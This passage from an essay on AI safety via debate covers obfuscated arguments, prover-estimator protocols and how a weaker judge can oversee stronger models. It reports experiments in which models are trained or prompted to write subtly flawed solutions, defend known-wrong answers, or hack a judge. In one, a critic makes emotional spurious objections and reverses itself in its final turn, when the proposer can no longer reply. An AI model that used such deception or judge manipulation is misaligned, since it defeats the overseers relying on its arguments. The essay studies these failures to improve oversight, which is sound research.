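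A more basic difficulty, which the paper acknowledges, is that nobody can run the procedure the proof uses to construct Bob's probabilities. The procedure starts with equal probabilities for all combinations, looks for a test based on Alice's strategy that can distinguish Bob's draws from the true answers, corrects the probabilities, and repeats until no such test works. The number of corrections is limited, which keeps Bob's circuit small, but each correction uses the true answers. The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but training would have to find it in some other way. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* makes the same point about debate in general, and adds that a few errors by the judge can cause many errors in what the debaters learn.

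### True arguments that the rules reject

Prover-estimator debate therefore protects the judge from obfuscated arguments but also rejects some honest ones. An honest prover may know that every subclaim is true and still lose if a single error would overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this unavoidable in their protocol, which can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They also argue that people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on many uncertain judgements all being right.

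Mathematical proofs are unstable in this sense, since one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate the rest. That would work for RSA-2048, because a proof checker can verify the primality test. It wouldn't help with an argument that a bridge is safe because each of its 1,000 welds is sound, since the soundness of a weld isn't a mathematical claim.

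(Couldn't the overseer just set $\rho$ to 1,000? The theorem allows it, but the honest payoff after one split would then be one in a million. In general, it takes on the order of $\rho^d$ debates to get a useful training signal. When $\rho$ equals $q$, that is as many debates as there are claims at the bottom, and the overseer might as well check them all.)

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the first version of the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In the comments, Barnes praised the technical work but said that it shouldn't substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen the problem as one of completeness. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but she wanted a way to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples in the 2020 post,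 since it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't change people's views much.

One of Barnes's two hopes was that the problem rarely comes up in practice. The 2020 post had sketched a general recipe for obfuscated arguments, in which the debater repeatedly defends a related subclaim that has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. Barnes now thought it plausible that this recipe doesn't work for arbitrary claims. Honest debaters might also usually find a short, stable argument if they looked for independent lines of evidence. She could easily think of exceptions, such as a model that has learned to translate without ever seeing a translation, but they may be uncommon.

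The other hope is a protocol that can detect when the debaters would know where to look for a flaw. A mathematically competent debater can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma about primality is right, but can't tell which interval contains a factor. A judge who could detect this difference could accept the primality argument and reject the interval argument, even though both are long and unstable. None of the protocols here does this, but the trapdoor test comes closest because it is meant to measure what a debater can answer.

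### Why it is hard to do without stability

Li and colleagues, all four of whom also co-wrote the corrected prover-estimator paper, found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds the limit $\rho$, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using weights from the same calculation, and Alice must defend her answer to it. For a two-thirds majority, this amounts to picking one of the supporting papers at random.

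If Alice is lying, each pick has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of hitting a false answer, so over $d$ levels Bob catches her with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, that is 1 in 64, and 293 separate debates would catch her at least 99 per cent of the time. If each split has 99 parts, the bottom level has almost a million claims. Bob never has to know which answers are false, and for a majority vote his calculation is easy even with 99 papers. The guarantee holds for every individual question, and each debater does best by following the honest strategy whatever the other does.

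The factoring lie fails at the first step, because a claim that $q$ intervals are all empty has sensitivity $q$. A true claim of the same form fails for the same reason. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can use people's verdicts but no information about how they reach them. Any such protocol needs on the order of $\rho^d$ verdicts, even with an honest Bob helping the judge. The bound holds for every individual argument in which each split has sensitivity at least $\rho$ and the claims at the bottom are all different.

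Much the same limit applies with only one debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a single AI system, which has to convince a judge who spot-checks its work. The method works if the conclusion would survive a small share of wrong answers. If it would survive errors in 1 per cent of the answers, the judge needs on the order of 100 checks, however many answers there are. (The version that needs this few checks is secure only against dishonest systems that run in polynomial time.) The paper cites a theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method can work for all computations. If a result depends on every one of a long list of unpredictable answers, the judge has to check them all.

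This makes the loss of unstable arguments seem less like a defect of one protocol. To recover them, a judge would need more than random checks, such as a formal proof or a good reason to think the opponent would have found a flaw. Li and colleagues note that interactive proofs in complexity theory gain much of their power by using the judge's own program, but think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement.

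### How much the judge has to read

The judge's workload can be very small if the debaters are powerful enough. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure this workload by the number of bits the judge reads from the question and the debate. They prove that for inputs of $n$ bits, reading a number of bits proportional to $\log n$ is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide.

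Suppose a circuit with $m$ logic gates would settle the question. One debater again writes out every step, here the output of each gate, and the other names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads the gate's name, which takes $\log_2 m$ bits, then three more bits for its output and two inputs. For a million gates, that is 23 bits.

The paper gives a figure of about 20 queries for a million-bit input, regardless of the problem's difficulty. That is close to the minimum for any question that depends on the whole input, but harder questions may need more. If the circuit that settles the debate has $n^2$ gates, this method takes 43 bits, still a tiny fraction of the input.

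*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) strengthens one protocol with an extra check. This gives the judge more to verify, but the debaters' sampling work in each round stays the same.

None of this reduces the work of finding the bad step. The 43-bit judge still needs an opponent who can name the right gate. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so an opponent would answer the factoring lie by factoring the number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether so few queries are enough when the debaters' computing power is limited.

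## Where ordinary argument differs from a cryptographic puzzle

Prover-estimator debate turns away true arguments that a single error would overturn, because a lie like the factoring one could have the same form. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often a debater could build such a lie about an ordinary question, such as whether a drug is safe. A planted falsehood relies on six conditions:

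- The maker can efficiently produce claims that he knows are false.
- There is an exact test of whether a claim is true.
- True claims of the same kind look the same to anyone without the secret.
- The refuter has no other route to the answer.
- The maker can make the puzzle bigger whenever he likes.
- Capable people have tried in public to solve such puzzles and failed.

### What the liar knows

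People can build false arguments on purpose. The writer Julian Sanchez wrote in a 2009 blog post that he could often make a convincing case for nonsense on a subject he knew well, but that a specialist would see through it. He knows where his argument fails because of expertise that other specialists share, whereas someone who multiplies two secret primes is the only person who knows the factors.

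Lies about private facts are closer to the puzzle. An embezzler knows the accounts are false because he took the money, and a scientist who invents a drug trial knows that no trial took place. The invented trial may be the best ordinary match for a planted falsehood. If the scientist has a computer draw results for 200 patients from a realistic distribution, no analysis of those numbers alone can expose him, since real patients could have produced the same ones. He can add another 2,000 patients in a second. More computing power wouldn't help the refuter, so in that respect this lie is harder to expose than a planted clique. But she can ask to see the patients' records or run the trial again.

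The claim about the trial is also exact, since those patients either took the drug or didn't. Many claims are vaguer. FactCheck.org's *Health Care and the "One Way Hash"* discusses the argument that American health care is clearly superior to European health care. Two people could agree on every price and survival rate and still disagree about whether American care is clearly superior, so nobody can plant a single hidden fact that makes the claim false.

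Misleading arguments often contain detectable flaws, too. In *Identifying Flawed Reasoning in Contrarian Claims about Climate Change*, Flack, Cook and colleagues (2026) analysed claims from across a broad classification and found a fallacy in every one. Two of the most common were cherry picking and slothful induction, which means refusing to draw the conclusion that the evidence supports. This is encouraging, but it may be partly a selection effect. Scientists already know that these claims are wrong, and a claim with a flaw that nobody could locate might never have made the list. Oversimplification, another common fault, also occurs in plenty of true popular science. According to the summary of the study on the website Skeptical Science, unstated premises can also hide where an argument misleads.

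### Ways around the flaw

People can often refute a conclusion without finding the flaw in the argument for it. Zeno argued that Achilles can never overtake a tortoise that has a head start, because he must first reach each place the tortoise has just left. Philosophers have disagreed for more than two thousand years about exactly what is wrong with this argument, but anyone can refute its conclusion by watching a race.

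The primality test in the RSA-2048 debate was also independent evidence, but to the judge it was a second long argument. A race is more useful because the judge can watch it.

The judge's own knowledge can also expose a false claim without a search for the hidden flaw. Suppose an inventor shows the judge a sealed box that keeps a 10-watt bulb lit, and claims it will do so forever. A judge who knows that energy is conserved can reject the claim without opening the box. Without that knowledge, the judge can still test the claim by leaving the bulb on. If the box weighs a kilogram, even a good battery of that weight would run down in about a day.

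Arguments about one-off decisions are closer to the cryptographic puzzle, because independent evidence may come too late to help. If two AI systems debate whether to sign a treaty, nobody can run a trial signing first, and the first independent evidence may arrive after any damage is done.

In ordinary argument, a false claim also has to fit with the answers to other questions. A lie about the factors of one random number can't contradict anything the liar says about another. But a debater who mistranslates a word from a language the judge can't read has to mistranslate it in every other sentence where it occurs, and those sentences must still make sense. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* regarded translation as one of the worst cases for debate, but thought it might be hard even there to tell a lie that didn't soon contradict itself.

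A commenter on the post by Barnes and Christiano was more pessimistic about consistency, arguing that wrong beliefs come in sets and that people explain away each contradiction with another belief from the set. That seems right about religions and ideologies, whose followers have had centuries to work on them. But a debater who invents a lie for one occasion has to invent the rest of the set under questioning, though a very capable AI system might manage it.

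### Getting warmer

A combination lock with six dials of ten digits has a million settings. A thief needs at most 60 tries if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, but may need a million if nothing happens until all six are right.

Searching for a prime factor is like trying to open the silent lock. After a billion failed divisions, the refuter has crossed off a billion candidates but has no idea whether she is close. (The number field sieve works in stages, so its users can tell how much of the job is left, but they learn nothing useful about the factors until the end.)

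FactCheck.org explains one-way functions by comparing the ease of squaring 125 with the difficulty of finding the square root of 15,625. But each wrong guess at the square root shows whether the next should be higher or lower. A guess of 100 gives 10,000, which is too low, and 150 gives 22,500, which is too high. The number halfway between them, 125, is the answer.

We can remove the feedback that guides each guess by keeping only the remainder after dividing the square by 10,403. Guesses of 1,000, 1,050 and 1,100 then give 1,312, 10,185 and 3,252, which don't show whether to guess higher or lower. Finding square roots of this kind is as hard as factoring the number we divide by.

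Most inquiries produce hints along the way. An auditor who finds $10,000 missing from a year's accounts can compare the monthly totals with the bank's, then the daily totals for the month that doesn't match. This finds the right day in at most 43 comparisons.

Software can resemble a cryptographic puzzle more closely than ordinary argument does. A programmer can add a back door that opens only for one secret 20-letter message, and store only a cryptographic hash of that message. Testing other messages doesn't reveal how close they are to the secret one. But someone who reads the code can see that the program checks for a particular message, even if she can't tell which one.

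### Making the argument longer

A debater can lengthen the argument about whether a particular bridge is safe, but nobody can add digits to the question itself, as they could with a cryptographic puzzle. Barnes and Christiano use an example in formal logic to explain their recipe for obfuscated arguments.

Let $F$ be the false claim. The debater picks a statement $A$ that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "$A$" and "if $A$ then $F$". Since $F$ is false, "if $A$ then $F$" is false in formal logic exactly when $A$ is true. So exactly one of his two assertions is false, and which one depends on whether $A$ is true.

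If the opponent attacks "$A$", the arguer picks another uncertain statement, $B$, and asserts "if $B$ then $A$" and "if (if $B$ then $A$) then $A$". If $A$ is false, exactly one of these is false, depending on $B$. He can split "if $A$ then $F$" in the same way, which gives four assertions, each with a one in four chance of being the false one. After ten levels of splitting there are 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false.

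The length protects him less than it seems to. If the opponent can find out whether $A$ is true, she knows which half contains the false assertion, and finding out whether the next statement is true tells her which quarter. Ten answers are enough to find the false assertion among the 1,024. Exposing the lie is therefore only about as hard as settling the individual statements.

The debater could use statements that nobody can settle, such as that it rained in Athens on the day Socrates was born. But then he must also assert that if it rained that day, the bridge is safe. A logician counts that as true if the day was dry, but an ordinary judge would reject it without knowing the weather, because the rain has nothing to do with the bridge. To persuade people, the debater needs a supply of statements that bear on the bridge's safety, are about as likely to be true as false, and stay unsettled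 when an expert looks into them.

Few arguments get as much scrutiny as RSA numbers, which people have publicly tried to factor. If a blog post has gone unanswered for a year, perhaps nobody able to refute it has read it. Published mathematics is the closest comparison. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a mistake in 1890. But Kempe wasn't lying, and he couldn't have produced another equally hard-to-find mistake on demand. His conclusion was also true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976.

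### One-way hash arguments

In the same 2009 post, Sanchez compared some bad arguments to one-way functions, calling them "one way hash" arguments. A layman finds such an argument easy to follow and slightly clever, but anyone rebutting it has to explain a series of unfamiliar ideas before reaching the point. The dishonest side also only has to sound plausible, while the honest side may have to try the audience's patience. His examples came from online debates between biologists and supporters of intelligent design.

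One example is the argument that American health care must be better than European health care because Americans with cancer are more likely to be alive five years after diagnosis. FactCheck.org takes about 40 words to state this argument and about 190 to answer it.

Survival rates can rise without anyone living longer, for two reasons. First, survival is counted from diagnosis, so an earlier diagnosis lengthens it even if the patient dies at the same age. If two people die of the same cancer at 70, and doctors found it when one was 64 and the other 67, only the first counts as a five-year survivor. Second, screening finds harmless tumours. If 40 out of 100 patients survive, and screening adds 100 people whose tumours would never have hurt them, the survival rate rises from 40 to 70 per cent.

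None of this is hard to compute, and an epidemiologist would probably think of both points as soon as she heard the argument. The answer does take up the listener's time, here at a ratio of about five to one. That ratio shows no sign of growing with the size of the argument, since ten such claims should take about ten times as long to answer as one.

A speaker can win a debate that has a time limit even if each claim takes only five times as long to answer as to state. At that ratio, ten minutes of claims would take fifty minutes to answer. A commenter on *Making a hash of it* (Farrell, 2009), which discusses Sanchez's post, gave the example of the creationist Duane Gish, who was famous for making dozens of doubtful claims and more or less declaring victory when his opponent ran out of time to answer them.

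An overseer can allow more time, or can let the opponent pick one claim and have the judge settle only that one. The second remedy works if the speaker has to stand by every claim. Otherwise he can drop the one that failed and point to the rest.

Sanchez advises lay readers to defer to expert consensus, because judging such arguments on their merits will mislead them more often than judging who is credible. This is sensible advice about cancer statistics, but it is much less useful to the judge of an AI debate, where the best experts on the question may be the two debaters, who disagree.

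### A few phrases in a long law

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses Robert Moses to show how much effort it could take to check an AI system's work. Moses, who built many of New York's bridges and highways without holding elected office, drafted laws that gave him more power than the legislators who passed them realised. If an AI system drafted a law, knowledgeable lawyers would have to check all of it for similar tricks. The post suggests bringing in an equally skilled opponent instead.

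99% Invisible's *The Power Broker #7*, a podcast episode about Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses, describes the law Moses wrote in the late 1930s for the authority that ran the Triborough Bridge. Such authorities normally sold bonds to pay for a project, repaid them from tolls and then closed. Section 9 of the new law let this one issue new bonds to pay off the old ones, so it could stay in debt, and therefore in existence, indefinitely. Other phrases let it handle any road connected to a park, and any road connected to one of those roads. Each dollar of yearly tolls could support about $18 of borrowing, so $4.5 million a year could raise $81 million.

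This resembles a planted clique in that each clause looked harmless by itself, Moses knew which ones mattered, and anyone could check them once somebody had pointed them out. But finding them didn't require a huge search. Mayor La Guardia asked his legal advisers to look at the law only after it had passed, and then discovered how much power Moses had gained. A suspicious lawyer could also have asked when the authority would close, which would have led to the rules in Section 9 about repaying its bonds.

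Sometimes the trick in a law or contract lies in how its clauses combine. A law with 200 clauses has 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. That is too many for a human lawyer to check but not for a computer, and if the trick involves a fixed number of clauses, the number of combinations grows only polynomially with the length of the law. A drafter can always add more clauses, so laws and contracts are probably the best ordinary example of a puzzle that its maker can enlarge.

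The late discovery mattered because, according to 99% Invisible, the authority's powers became part of its contracts with bondholders, which the legislature couldn't cancel. So even a refutation that takes a lawyer only one afternoon is useless if it comes after the vote.

Secrecy helped Moses as well. The courts treated the records of public authorities like those of private companies, as Caro (1974) explains in *The Power Broker*, so people who doubted Moses's claim that he had never made a political deal had no facts to test it with. A faster computer would not have helped them, but access to the files would have. (Caro thinks that the public might not have understood the files even then.)

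Two debaters could settle what Section 9 permitted far more easily than whether New York should have permitted it, because there is no exact test of whether the law was a bad one. Caro's book links Moses to New York's decline, but Ballon and Jackson (2015) report in *Robert Moses and the Modern City* that his reputation has been rising since the 1980s, because people fear that layers of public review have left the city unable to carry out ambitious projects.

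### What experts know but can't lay out

In both cases, a specialist could have said what was wrong, but Barnes and Christiano argue that specialists often can't. They think experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident about far more questions than they could settle for a layperson with an explicit argument of reasonable length. Experts have concepts that make their reasoning much shorter, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience rather than because they could derive them from simpler principles.

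An argument broken into steps that a layperson can follow may have a very different structure from the expert's thinking, which leaves room for hidden flaws. A chess master may see at a glance that White is losing. Suppose someone claims that White can hold the game, and lists a defence against each of 500 attacks. The master knows that at least one of the defences must fail, but she can't tell which from her first impression.

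Barnes and Christiano point out that a debater who could find any flaw in an argument may still be unable to convince the judge that she could. The judge therefore learns little when she fails to find one.

A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* replies that obfuscated arguments have a recognisable structure. They have to spread the chance of error over many steps, so that no step looks much worse than the others. This is easy with ranges of possible factors but may often be hard elsewhere, and debaters may be able to tell when it is. The commenter proposes trying to build an obfuscated argument about primality testing and seeing whether there is a reason it's difficult.

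Another reply in that thread distinguishes weak obfuscation from the kind that relies on factoring. If the question is which of many designs is best, a debater may offer the best one found so far while knowing that more work could turn up a better one. This probably happens often, but the opponent can usually win with more computing time. The judge can give the extra time to each side in turn and see whether the winner changes. In the factoring case, a bit more time doesn't help, because the gap between finding nothing and finding a factor is so wide. The remaining task, according to this reply, is to show that wide gaps occur only with extra structure that a protocol can exploit.

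Nobody has yet shown that a wide gap between the effort of building a falsehood and the effort of exposing it requires a lot of structure. The known puzzles with wide gaps have a lot of it, but that may be because mathematicians designed them or chose them for study. A wide gap without any structure might just look like a hard question. The main evidence against the requirement comes from debates about physics problems, in which people ran into obfuscated arguments without using any cryptography.

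### When words change their meaning

Liars can also reinterpret a claim made in natural language after hearing an objection, an advantage they don't have in number theory. The claim that 10,403 has no prime factor between 90 and 110 means the same thing throughout a debate. But a debater who calls a drug safe can explain, once his opponent mentions heart patients, that he meant safe for healthy adults. If she then finds a healthy adult it harmed, he can say he meant safe compared with other drugs. Each reinterpretation takes almost no computation, and his opponent may never get to refute any version of the claim.

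*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, proposes cross-examination as the remedy for ambiguity. The overseer saves a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of where the debate went next, so it can't pick the most convenient meaning. If the copy says that "safe" covers heart patients and the debater now says otherwise, the opponent can quote both answers to the judge.

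Some sentences are hard to call true or false even when everyone knows what they mean. Barnes and Christiano's example is "the King of France is bald", since France has no king. Under their rules, the question is therefore which of two answers is better, not whether a claim is true.

The rules also deal with statements that are true but misleading, like the cancer survival rates. In each round, the debaters can argue about which overall answer is better given everything said so far, so the honest debater can accept the survival rates and attack the conclusion drawn from them.

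Barnes and Christiano found that obfuscated arguments remain possible under all these rules. The opponent in the chess example can explain exactly what he means by each of his 500 defences, and give the same explanation every time, without knowing which defence fails.

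## Experiments with debaters and records from practice

Debates between people led Barnes and Christiano to worry about obfuscated arguments. In 2020 they and their colleagues argued both sides of physics problems, looked for dishonest ways to win, and changed the rules to block them.

### Debates about physics

The debaters, who were project members and paid contractors, knew more physics than the judges. The judges were online workers. The first ones often paid little attention or reasoned poorly, so Barnes and Christiano introduced an entry test. A judge had to answer five reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. Missing an easy question suggested that the judge would be unable to solve the much harder debate problems alone.

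One problem asked what happens to the water level when icebergs with different things inside them melt. Others involved a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. To keep the debaters from spending time arguing about definitions, another person explained what the wording of a problem meant. This person knew about as much physics as the judges and didn't see the debate.

A debater who wanted to choose which part of an argument to examine next had to give up a small part of their score. As Barnes explained on AXRP, an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can do this several times, expose the mistake, and win back the lost points. A dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points and finds nothing. But if the honest debater doesn't know where the mistake is, she gives up points each time she guesses where to look.

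Honest arguments were also long. Barnes and Christiano published two that had about 30 claims each, with less than half of the argument written out. The two sides barely disagreed about the claims at the bottom of the arguments. In the largest disagreement, one side was almost certain of a claim and the other gave it a 96 per cent probability.

A judge can't easily settle such a small disagreement. Suppose the honest debater says 99.9 per cent, her opponent says 96, and each scores the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer. If the claim is true, she beats him by 0.04 points, but if it is false, she loses by 3.7. Her expected score is therefore higher than his only if the judge is about 99 per cent sure the claim is true. Barnes and Christiano mention the same threshold and think it is probably unreasonable to expect judges to reach it. Yet the disagreement matters a lot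 to the conclusion. If an argument needs 30 independent claims and each is 96 per cent likely, the chance that all are true is only 29 per cent.

Barnes and Christiano thought, as far as they could tell, that a dishonest debater could construct an argument with a hard-to-find flaw for every physics question they studied. In the examples they published, the early steps of the argument did not show which half contained the mistake. They were less sure how much the tactic helps in a debate without formal rules, where a dishonest debater can also change the subject or pretend to misunderstand an objection.

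This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Barnes said on AXRP that they had made a number of these arguments and looked them over, but hadn't robustly shown by experiment that the tactic works. She also thought some of the mechanics arguments looked a bit suspicious, because using energy is usually a simpler way to get the answer. In the comments on the 2020 post, a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws. Barnes replied that nobody had tested this systematically and that she would be excited to see someone do so.

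Barnes and Christiano also don't report how long the dishonest arguments took to write or how long anyone spent looking for the mistakes, so we can't use the debates to compare the effort of building a falsehood with the effort of refuting it. We don't know whether a physicist seeing one of these arguments for the first time would have found the flaw, or how long it would have taken.

Without luck, finding the flaw seemed to require checking every claim. An argument with 60 claims needs 60 checks, but the dishonest debater also had to write 60 claims, so by this count the gap between the work of writing the argument and the work of checking it is small. The gap becomes serious when the argument is too long for anyone to write out and the debate follows only one path through it.

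Checking every claim can also be unreliable. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. If judges wrongly object to 5 per cent of sound steps, an argument with 60 steps and one real mistake will produce about three false alarms, and the mistake will be hard to tell apart from them.

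### Teaching a model to write wrong solutions

Much of the early research on debate used questions about a short story. In some of these experiments, the debaters could read the whole story and the judge couldn't. According to the summary in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), short debates between people didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy, and a later study found that debate helped with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4. A debater who has the story can refute many lies by quoting a sentence, so these experiments provide little evidence about lies that take a lot of computation to refute.

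Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied school mathematics problems instead, where the advantage came from ability. They trained a small model, the verifier, to recognise correct solutions, then trained a much larger model to write solutions that the verifier would accept. Half the time they prompted the larger model to be helpful and rewarded it for solutions that were convincing and correct. The rest of the time they prompted it to be "sneaky" and rewarded it for solutions that were convincing and wrong. After each round, they trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions and repeated the game.

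The sneaky model's early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones were mostly sound, with one subtle flaw, such as an equation that didn't match the words of the problem. When GPT-4 graded small portions of these solutions, the average grade rose over the rounds, but the worst portion's grade stayed very low. So a stronger reader could still find the flaw by checking the solution piece by piece.

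Kirchner and colleagues also gave human checkers 45 seconds for each solution. The checkers judged a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions correctly, but that share fell in later rounds. (This part comes from a pilot study whose design, the researchers say, had some flaws.)

This experiment comes closer than the others to measuring how much effort it takes to build a falsehood, because the researchers counted the training steps a sneaky model needed before it could reliably fool the verifier. The number tended to rise from round to round, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. When the verifier had a hundredth of the larger model's compute, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, some attacks still worked until the fourth round.

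These training steps teach the sneaky model a reusable method for fooling a verifier. Once it has learned the method, it can write another wrong solution with as little computation as a right one. Attacks on cryptography are similar, in that they take a lot of work to discover but anyone can reuse them. A new verifier can make the method useless, though, and the sneaky model then needs more training.

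A sneaky model also has to avoid giving the right answer by accident, so it in effect has to solve the problem first. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) removes this need by telling the model the right answer. Someone who plants a clique doesn't have this problem, because planting the clique makes the claim false.

### Questioning a liar

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a weaker model can catch a stronger one that is lying. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the right answers to 198 difficult science questions and told it to defend a wrong answer to each. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could challenge it for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers, or 6.1 per cent. In a second version, they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence. Haiku then accepted 18, or 9.1 per cent, but the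 difference could easily be due to chance.

In other runs the stronger model answered as well as it could, and the researchers counted how often the questioner accepted its original answer. Humanity's Last Exam is a much harder set of questions from many fields.

| Questions | Model answering | Model questioning | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
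| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On the science questions, Haiku accepted honest mistakes more often than deliberate lies, probably because Sonnet made its mistakes on the hardest questions but had to lie about easy ones too. On the harder exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. The third row shows that another questioner did better on that exam, but both models are different there, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better questioning.

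Haiku may not have known enough to recognise a bad answer, which would explain these results without a hidden puzzle. More rounds of questioning wouldn't necessarily have helped. Whether the cause is ignorance or a hidden puzzle, an overseer sees a wrong answer survive questioning, but the overseer can deal with ignorance by using a better-informed questioner.

### False objections

The dishonest side in a debate can be the critic. If a critic falsely objects to a correct answer, the honest debater has to refute the objection. Experiments in 2026 found that training encourages such objections.

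Wells and colleagues (2026), in *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to debate solutions to competition mathematics problems. One copy of the model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker 8-billion-parameter model judged. The proposed solutions became more accurate, but in the longer version of the debate, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions after about 50 training steps.

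The transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to call every solution incomplete or inadequate in harsh, emotional language. In the longer debates it would first agree that the solution looked correct, then denounce it in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge resisted for longer but showed the same trend.

This kind of objection takes hardly any work to make. A critic can say "the proof is incomplete" without naming the missing step, and to refute this the proposer must show that nothing is missing, which is another claim of absence. Doubly-efficient debate avoids this problem by making the critic point to a specific step, which the judge then checks. Wells and colleagues suggest penalizing the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time, but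 they don't know whether these fixes would keep working.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind had more success with a similar game. They used harder mathematics problems, a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash as both debaters, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that never changed. For comparison, they trained the same model to convince the judge without a critic. That model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

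With a critic, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed near it. The peak was 72.6 per cent without a critic, 74.7 with one, and 77.3 when the researchers trained the model on the true answers. The critic added only two percentage points, about 45 per cent of the gain from training on the true answers. Staying near the peak matters more than that gain, since an overseer without the true answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

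The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post about the experiment that even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge must reject the solution because of a catastrophic flaw. They don't require the critic to be honest, because they discard it after training and keep only the model that proposes solutions. But they worry that the limit could also exclude good objections. FactCheck.org's answer to the argument about cancer survival is about 190 words long, which would have exceeded the limit.

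Other experiments give a mixed picture of when debate helps:

- Gould and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, generated many candidate arguments and kept the ones that best persuaded a judge. Where this led to judges being fooled, adding rounds of debate reduced the problem. Optimising the critic as well as the proposer made little difference.
- Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with having one model argue for an answer by itself. Debate did better only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.
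- Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models on prover-estimator games. The models settled into strategies that exploited weaknesses in the estimator or conveyed no information.

The theorem about prover-estimator debate shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find it. Guan and Hou's result is consistent with the theorem, but suggests that finding a good estimator may be a serious practical problem.

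None of these experiments reports how much computation it took to build a falsehood and how much it took to refute it. A word limit restricts what the critic shows the judge, but Kenton and colleagues' experiment did not limit how long the critic could reason privately. A judge's accuracy also depends on both whether the critic found the flaw and whether the judge believed the critic. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides sets of difficult problems and solutions with the errors marked, so researchers can test whether a debater found the real flaw or won with a bad objection. To calculate the ratio between the work of building a falsehood and the work of refuting it, they would also have to record the work that went into making each flawed solution.

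### Arguing against one's own beliefs

In most of these experiments, "lying" means defending an answer that the researchers know to be wrong, though the model may think it is right. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied the other part of lying, which is saying what you don't believe.

Researchers asked four models for their opinions on 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, and kept the 145 on which every model answered consistently when the wording changed. The models then debated each other, each taking three turns of about 200 words, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. All four debaters were more persuasive when they defended their original opinions.

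Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge's own opinions could also explain it. In debates where both sides spoke at once, the judge chose the same position on a given question about 85 per cent of the time, whoever was defending it. If the debaters' opinions usually matched the judge's, a model that defended its own opinion would usually be defending the judge's too, and might win for that reason.

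When GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated the ones that went against the model's opinion as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to give more evidence. So the experiment gives no sign that a model struggles to argue well for something it doesn't believe, at least when both arguments have the same length. Because the questions had no agreed answers, the experiment can't show whether false claims are harder to defend than true ones.

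### Wording that sways a judge

A debater who finds the flaw must still persuade the judge that it is one. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how much rhetoric can interfere with this. They generated debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the 68 debates, they rewrote one side's arguments to add jargon, length, a logical fallacy or repeated appeals to the first thing the judge had heard. The rewritten side was correct in some debates and wrong in others.

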